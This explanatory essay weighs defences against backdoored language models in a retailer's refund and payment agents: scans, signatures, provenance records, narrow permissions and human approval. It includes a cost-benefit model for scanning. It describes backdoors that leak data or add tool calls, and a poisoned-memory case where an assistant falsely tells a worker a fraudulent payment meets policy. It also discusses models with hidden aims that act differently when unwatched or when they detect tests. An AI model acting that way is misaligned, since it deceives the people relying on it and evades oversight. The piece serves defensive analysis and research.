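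**Nobody has publicly confirmed a large loss from a learned backdoor.** A small leak might go unnoticed, but a very large loss would be harder to miss, so the lack of cases is some evidence that the risk is low. The strength of that evidence depends on how many companies share a model. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent for a year and none suffers a serious loss. If their risks are independent, we can be 95% confident that each company's yearly risk is below about 0.03%.

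Now suppose that the 10,000 companies use only five upstream models between them, and that a backdoor would hit everyone who uses the same model. There are then only five independent observations. If $r$ is the yearly chance that a given model causes a serious loss, the highest value that five clean results can't rule out is:

$$(1-r)^5=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx 0.45$$

The real risk is surely far below 45%, but a year without losses doesn't prove it. The fifth premise therefore makes the lack of past losses less reassuring.

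Detectors miss attacks and raise false alarms, but a cheap scan that catches some backdoors can still be worth running on a valuable system. Help Net Security also points out that defending against poisoned data takes far more work than planting it, which supports the first premise and counts against the sixth. If poison is that much harder to find than to plant, limiting what it can do may be a better use of money.

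A clean scan can make people careless. Suppose a scanner catches half of all backdoors. After a clean result, the retailer feels safer and raises the agent's refund limit from $100 to $300. The chance of a backdoor has roughly halved, but each refund a backdoor triggers could cost three times as much, so the retailer's expected loss is about 50% higher than before the scan. With a scanner that catches only 10% of backdoors, raising the possible loss by just over 11% would cancel the benefit.

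The retailer can avoid this by setting the agent's permissions before the scan and not changing them afterwards. It should also record which kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, so that a manager who reads "no backdoor found" doesn't assume the scanner checked for extra tool calls.

### What the other defences cover

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the list came from that publisher and that the files haven't changed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard for signing models. If the retailer knows whose signature to expect, it can reject a stranger's altered copy even if the page looks genuine.

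A signature proves who published a model, but not that the model is free of backdoors. An attacker can sign their own backdoored model, and an honest company can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data. The NSA guidance quotes a similar warning that content credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from, help people judge whether content is authentic but can't establish on their own that it is true.

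**Provenance records.** The agencies also recommend an append-only record of changes to training data, in which each person signs the changes they make. If the retailer's vendor had kept one, it might show that a single contractor added all 200 leaking traces. NIST describes a related method, poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training samples that caused it. Both are mainly useful after someone has noticed an attack.

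An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, data sources and dependencies, according to BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems*. If a researcher announced a backdoor in a popular model, the retailer could search its inventories to find every agent built on that model. But an inventory is only as accurate as the information suppliers provide, so the search would miss a merged model if the backdoored component was undeclared.

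**Trusted suppliers.** The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring certificates that a model or dataset is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poison can honestly sign such a certificate. The guidance also suggests that suppliers describe their filters and provide test results, which is more useful because a buyer can assess those. Downloading a model from its original maker instead of from a volunteer takes almost no extra effort and removes several unknown parties from the supply chain.

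**Narrow permissions and outbound limits.** NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that a malicious output does less damage. The retailer could restrict its agent to the current customer's record, cap the size of refunds and block messages to unapproved servers. After researchers found flaws that let malicious model repositories run code, Jeremy Powell, security chief at Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that mattered were "the unglamorous ones", meaning outbound controls, keeping systems separate and looking after passwords and keys.

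These limits work whether a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake caused the bad action. Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. An outbound filter therefore shouldn't be mistaken for a backdoor detector, but it can stop a leak without detecting the backdoor that caused it. It can't stop harm that the agent's permissions allow. For example, a coding agent with permission to write code can write code with a security flaw.

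**Human approval.** A person can't check every tool call, but they can check the risky ones. If 20 of the agent's 2,000 daily calls are large refunds and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them takes ten minutes a day. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation can still be misled. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a poisoned memory corrupts an assistant's policy check. The assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment meets every policy requirement, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

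| Defence | What it helps with | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Altered copies and false publishers | A backdoor in the publisher's own version |
| Provenance record or bill of materials | Tracing a problem and finding affected agents | Poison that nobody has noticed |
| Trusted supplier | Careless or malicious third parties | Poison that the supplier missed |
| Narrow permissions and outbound limits | Leaks and large unauthorised actions, whatever the cause | Harm through permitted actions |
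| Human approval | Risky actions that a reviewer can recognise | Harm that looks legitimate, such as subtle code flaws |
| Backdoor scan | Kinds of backdoor that the scanner can recognise | Other backdoors, prompt injections and mistakes |

### When is a scan worth its cost?

The expected loss from a backdoor is the product of four numbers:

$$E=p\times q\times L\times m$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has a backdoor, $q$ is the chance that someone triggers it, $L$ is the resulting loss, and $m$ is the share of backdoors that the scan misses. Without a scan, $m=1$, so scanning reduces the expected loss by $pqL(1-m)$.

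The scan costs $C$ to run. It also wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, and each false alarm costs $F$ to deal with. The scan is worth running if:

$$pqL(1-m)>C+(1-p)fF$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even point, the chance of a backdoor above which the scan is worth its cost:

$$p^*=\frac{C+fF}{qL(1-m)+fF}$$

One of the retailer's agents is an assistant that answers questions using public product pages and can't see customer records or send messages. Another can issue refunds and pay suppliers. We assume a backdoor in the assistant could cost $20,000 through bad answers, while one in the payment agent could cost $5 million.

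The same invented numbers apply to both. The scan costs $500 in computing and staff time, misses half of all backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Each false alarm costs $4,000, and an attacker has a 20% chance of triggering any backdoor that exists. The assumed 50% detection rate is lower than the 88% measured for Microsoft's scanner because nobody has shown that the scanner can find a backdoor that adds a tool call.

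| | Assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss, $L$ | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Saving if the model has a backdoor, $qL(1-m)$ | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Break-even chance of a backdoor, $p^*$ | About 32% | About 0.14%, or 1 in 700 |

The retailer shouldn't scan the assistant's model, because if it thought the chance of a backdoor was as high as 32%, it should choose another model. For the payment agent, whether to scan depends on where the model came from. A 1 in 700 chance seems possible for a merged model from an anonymous volunteer, but high for a well-known company's original release. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the scan would save $50 on average and cost about $700, including false alarms.

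The result also depends heavily on how well the scanner detects backdoors that misuse tools. If it catches only 5% of them, the payment agent's break-even point rises to about 1.4%, and if it catches none, the scan is never worth running.

Now compare the scan with tighter permissions. Suppose that for $10,000, the retailer can restrict the payment agent's outgoing messages and payments enough to cut the possible loss by 80%. Suppose also that prompt injections and ordinary mistakes together have a 2% chance of causing the same $5 million loss. The new limits then save:

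$$0.8\times0.02\times\$5{,}000{,}000=\$80{,}000$$

That saving doesn't depend on whether the model has a backdoor. The limits also reduce the possible loss from a backdoor to $1 million, which raises the scan's break-even point from 0.14% to 0.7%. Scanning first would hardly change the value of the limits, because a scan doesn't prevent injections or mistakes. A deployer with a small budget should therefore usually restrict its agent first, then decide whether a scan is still worthwhile.

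Scanning is much easier to justify further up the supply chain. If 1,000 companies use the same model in similar payment agents, one scan by the model's maker or a hub could protect all of them. With the original $5 million loss per company, the break-even point falls to about 1 in 700,000. A hub could start with its most widely used models instead of scanning millions of uploads. But makers and hubs usually bear little of the loss, so they may have no reason to pay for the scan.

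These calculations may understate the value of scanning powerful agents. A $5 million loss could bankrupt the retailer, so it might reasonably pay more for scanning than the expected saving. Attackers also have more reason to target models that people use for payments, so those models may be more likely to contain a backdoor.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST accepts that backdoors can survive fine-tuning and safety training. It says ordinary vulnerability scanning helps with some supply chain risks, but poisoned models need new methods. It mentions looking inside models for features linked to a backdoor and catching triggers while a model runs, and warns that finding poisoned data in a large training set may be very difficult. NIST also advises designing applications on the assumption that the model can't be trusted, and it doesn't rank detection above this.

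The joint guidance from the NSA and CISA concentrates on data. It recommends hashes, signatures, trusted sources and filters that remove suspicious samples before training. It also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist. This is sensible advice, but when a retailer downloads a finished model, the model's maker has already decided which web data to use.

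Two of the agencies' suggestions fit backdoors less well. One is to add enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely changed how many poisoned examples an attack needed. The other is to treat abrupt changes in performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as a sign of natural drift. A backdoored agent might show neither until someone triggers the backdoor.

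OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 experts to list ten risks for agents. One is supply chain vulnerabilities, where the list pays particular attention to tools and other components that agents load while running. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, recommends signed inventories, bills of materials and fixed component versions, so that an update can't silently change an agent. He also recommends narrow tool permissions, approval for individual actions and monitoring for unexpected tool use. His summary of key mitigations doesn't include scanning weights for backdoors.

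The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts, makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), so it doesn't settle how much priority detection should get. The report's press release, which AAP published, says that many safeguards are improving but that current ways of managing risk "remain fallible".

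The guidance therefore supports using detection alongside other defences, but not putting it first. It is weaker evidence about whether to scan at all, because NIST and the NSA published their advice before Microsoft released its scanner research. Microsoft, which has more reason than most to promote scanning, also recommends securing the development process, testing models and monitoring them in use.

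### Are planted backdoors good practice for finding hidden aims?

Some researchers also use planted backdoors to practise finding models with hidden goals of their own, which would be another reason to work on detection.

Planted backdoors are useful for this research because researchers know which models have them. They can build 50 models with a backdoor and 50 without, then measure how many a detector classifies correctly. They can't do this with hidden aims that arise naturally, because nobody has a collection of models known to have them. A research team could also practise the whole investigation, with one group planting a backdoor and another trying to find it.

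Planted backdoors may, however, be much easier to find than aims a model developed on its own. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, which a model that developed its own aims wouldn't have. Such a model might also respond to a whole situation instead of a particular phrase, and pursue its aims differently each time, which would defeat a scanner designed to find a fixed response.

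Hidden aims might be easier to find than planted backdoors in one respect. An attacker can choose a meaningless string as a trigger, but a model with its own aims would have to respond to something relevant to those aims, such as evidence that nobody was watching. Testers can try to simulate that situation, but the simulation has to be convincing because some models can already tell tests from real use.

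Researchers can make the practice more realistic by planting behaviour that depends on a situation and has no fixed output. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models are closer to this than a model that repeats one hostile sentence. But these models also learned their behaviour from examples researchers wrote for the purpose, so a detector might detect traces of that training instead of the loyalty.

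For now, tests on planted backdoors are more useful for ruling detectors out than for approving them. A detector that can't find a simple planted backdoor probably won't find a subtler hidden aim, unless it relies on something that only the hidden aim produces. Success on planted backdoors is much weaker evidence that a detector will find hidden aims. Detectors might one day help to find such aims, which is a good reason for AI developers and governments to fund research on them. But that possibility doesn't change the retailer's calculation, because it doesn't make the retailer's payment agent any safer today.
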